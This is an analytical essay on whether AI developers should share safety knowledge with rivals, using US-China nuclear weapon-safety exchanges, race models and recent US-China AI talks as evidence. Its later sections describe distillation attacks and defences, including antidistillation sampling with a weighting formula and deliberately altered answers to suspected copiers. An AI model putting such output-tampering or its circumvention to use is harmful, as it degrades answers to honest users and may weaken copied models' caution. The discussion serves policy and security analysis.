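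After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists might seize Pakistani nuclear weapons. According to press accounts, it spent nearly $100 million to help Pakistan secure them, providing training and equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. It withheld its code locks (PALs), partly for legal reasons and partly because sharing them might reveal too much about American warheads. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Pakistan says it developed its own code locks. A Chinese AI developer might be just as wary of monitoring software from an American rival.

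### Laboratory exchanges with China

In the early 1980s, staff at China's nuclear test site asked for American help with PALs. They made the request to Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the site's first Western visitor. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, Hecker (2026) reports in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and campaigned for closer contact with China, so he is not a neutral witness.

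By 1994 Hecker's laboratory had concluded that China designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accident that set off the explosive at a single point could cause a significant nuclear explosion. That October Hecker visited China's weapons academy, where his hosts were particularly interested in making weapons safer. He recommended including weapon safety in a joint programme, along with basic science, nonproliferation and converting defence work to civilian use.

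The State Department approved only work on nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Many officials worried about espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories therefore shared ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material, checking compliance with treaties and controlling exports, but nothing about making warheads safer. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

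The exchanges ended in 1999 after a congressional investigation concluded, in the Cox Report, that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but thought it had probably used the information to improve its own designs rather than copy American ones. The panel also warned against ending scientific contacts that could make weapons safer. Congress discouraged contact anyway, and China broke off relations with the laboratories.

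Starting in 2004, both sides tried to restart the programme. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Hecker recounts that the Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", so the weapons laboratories never resumed their exchanges.

Exchanging scientists seems to have worked well where governments allowed it. Five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories by July 1994, and Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's system for safeguarding nuclear material. He found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent" at a civilian institute in Beijing in 1994, but saw them change dramatically over some 40 visits. The weapons academy gained much less. Its former head told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material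 protection and related subjects, and Hecker does not know how much of the civilian progress reached the weapons complex.

China improved its warheads even though America refused to help. Hecker's laboratory thought Russia might have helped China with PALs by 1994. China says a test in July 1996 demonstrated an explosive less likely to go off by accident. Official American contact with China on nuclear security has since lapsed again, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, helped to host a meeting of experts from both countries near Beijing in July 2026.

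### Trading knowledge for restraint

American officials treated help for China as a favour that might backfire. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that a leader could instead share knowledge in exchange for commitments. Their model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promised not to seek nuclear weapons and in return received help with civilian nuclear technology, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They ask whether a state that leads in AI could offer a similar bargain to one that is behind.

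In their mathematical model, two states are racing towards a transformative AI, and the leader is ahead by some number of discoveries. In each period, a state that does research has a probability φ (phi) of causing a failure, which makes both states lose an amount λ (lambda). Each state's expected loss per period is 2φλ if both do research and φλ if only the leader does. In one of their examples φλ is 0.25, so a deal in which the follower stops research cuts each state's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25.

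In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes for good. Cash payments would be less reliable, because a leader paying in instalments could stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and a follower paid in advance could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to threaten a new race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

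The size of the gap can decide whether a deal is possible. In the same example, the two states can make a deal only if they are exactly two discoveries apart. If the gap is one, the follower would rather try to win, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It does not always occur, because if the everyday benefits of AI are small enough, a sufficiently large gap prevents a race with or without a deal. Nobody can convert these discoveries into months, so the model can't be used to tell whether a three-month lag would allow a deal.

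The knowledge shared in the model is about AI in general, and safety improves mostly because fewer states do risky research. Stafford and Trager also assume that the follower runs no risk of failure when it uses discoveries the leader has already tested. The operators at Mayak, who had never learned the reasons for their safety rules, are a strong counterexample. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a related criticism of work by Trager and his colleagues, arguing that knowledge is not a commodity one can simply share, because it consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it.

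Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity also implies that a follower that kept its promise to stop research would gradually become worse at understanding what it received. A better bargain might let the follower continue with safety research and work on less dangerous systems. Stafford and Trager allow for something similar, noting that a lagging state might in practice do research in related areas.

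*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a less demanding arrangement between two firms. It responds to a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. The follower always races, while the leader stops when it gets too far ahead of what is safe and waits until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower gives up nothing while it is behind, so it should be easier to persuade to take part. But the model assumes that safety research advances at a fixed rate, so it cannot show how much sharing that research would help.

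### When help with safety backfires

Safety knowledge can also make a follower more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, began partly as research into keeping AI under human control. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. The last series of tests also helped them design lighter, smaller warheads.

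Another objection is that a government may take more risks with a safer weapon. It may store bombs without locks in pieces, far from any front line, but feel able to keep them assembled and ready to use if they have good locks. An AI developer might likewise add a better misuse filter and then release a more dangerous model behind it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race in which a follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, if it is not very capable or its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. Help that closed the gap could therefore cause the follower to start using the technology sooner.

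Both objections are much weaker if the follower already has the dangerous capability and intends to use it. The Soviet Union already had plenty of nuclear weapons in 1962, and telling it about locks did not add to its arsenal. Moonshot and Z.ai will probably keep releasing strong models whether or not anyone helps them with safety. The objections still apply to some of what an originator might share. It can describe an accident without revealing much about capability, but a technique that makes training more reliable may help a follower build a stronger model as much as a safer one.

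### What AI developers and governments share

Followers can already get several safety tools for free. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, software for testing models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in other models, and OpenAI published the weights of models that check text against a developer's own safety policy. These tools provide procedures, but a follower still has to decide what to test for and recognise when a result matters.

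Developers share more sensitive information in smaller groups. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, all large American companies at the time, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum is a sensible place to discuss a jailbreak nobody has fixed, but it did not include the developers that American officials worry about most.

Governments can test followers' models without inviting the developers to join anything. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 as proof that governments can publish results within days. Its author, a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The article proposes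 regular joint tests by close allies, building on a network of ten governments that already share evaluation methods. It also proposes using the results to justify restrictions and calls for the United States to weaken Chinese developers, which gives those developers little reason to cooperate.

Followers would learn more from such tests if governments privately told the developer how each safeguard failed before it released the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 suggests that at least some developers can find the time. The results need careful handling because, in the racing model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals cut back on safety when they learn they are closely matched, but a report on safeguards need not include a capability ranking.

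The United States and China also agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments said they planned another exchange in November (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

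An incident channel could pass on know-why if officials used it to explain the causes of accidents, as air-crash investigators do. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for incidents that threaten national security, so the channel may carry only emergency warnings. Each side also has reason to suspect the other's motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The nuclear exchanges gave similar grounds for suspicion. Three of the five Americans who visited China's test site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and Hecker says their hosts knew that only two were weapons scientists.

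### The conflict with measures against distillation

The US government is seeking safety talks with China while trying to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models. The joint advisory on distillation came out about two weeks before Xi's visit. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that built their models on "theft". A Moonshot engineer who discussed the company's training data with an American safety researcher might therefore be supplying evidence for sanctions. Accusations of theft ended the nuclear exchanges in 1999, and Lim and Kok describe such accusations as an obstacle to cooperation on AI.

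Restricting access can still be worthwhile, since it gives defenders more time to prepare. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that stopping distillation attacks would only slow Chinese progress, because Chinese companies also do serious research of their own. He favours punishing fraud and leaving distillation itself legal.

Slowing a follower might also make it more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from exploratory analysis after both pre-registered predictions had failed, and a company's board may not behave like players in a game.

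The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three immediate measures: detect suspicious use, share intelligence about it and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make copying less useful. Since a student model can pick up its teacher's caution along with its other traits, altered responses might also change what the student learns about safe behaviour.

One published method, antidistillation sampling, shows how this could happen. Before the teacher writes each token, the method uses a stand-in student to estimate how much each possible token would harm a real student that trained on it. It then makes the more harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form, each token gets this weight:

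weight = p × e^(λΔ)

Here p is the token's normal probability, Δ (delta) is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher normally chooses token A 80 per cent of the time and token B 20 per cent. If λΔ is 0 for A and 1 for B, their weights become 0.8 and 0.54, so the teacher chooses B about 40 per cent of the time. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that when this method cut the teacher's accuracy by about 20 per cent, it cut the student's by about 40 per cent. An honest customer whom the company mistook for a distiller would also get the worse answers.

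The method measures damage to the student by the student's performance on a chosen task, such as mathematics, and is not designed to preserve the words that convey caution. In Tang and Yen's experiments, much of a teacher's disposition towards harm passed through about 2 per cent of the token positions, so even sparse changes could affect the student's caution if they fell at those positions. They could also have no effect on caution, or weaken a bad habit that the student would otherwise have copied.

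There appears to be no published evidence on which of these happens. Researchers usually judge the defences by how well the student performs. *DistillGuard* (2026) measures the student's quality on target benchmarks, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) measures the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems.

A defence against distillation might delay a follower only briefly but make its model less safe for much longer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used antidistillation sampling against a small Qwen student, which performed worse as intended. The researchers then trained the student further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Students that had received low or mild doses of the altered answers caught up with one trained on normal answers. Reinforcement learning improves whatever it rewards, so a follower that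 rewarded only working code might repair its model's programming and leave any damage to its caution in place.

The damage may be small. A follower that trains its own refusals does not depend on the teacher for them, and if the defence keeps a model weak, the model can do less harm. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that distillation can speed the spread of capabilities that matter for safety, which is a good reason to resist it. A company could avoid the side effect by blocking suspected accounts, which gives the student no answers at all. But the agencies allege that the Chinese firms automatically switch to another route when a company blocks one, and that they check answers for signs of tampering.

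Companies that alter their answers do not yet know whether they are also making copies of their models less safe. An originator could test this without involving a rival by distilling its own model into two students, one from normal answers and one from altered ones, and giving both the same reinforcement learning. It could then compare how often the students refuse harmful requests and how they trade off their goals against harm to people.
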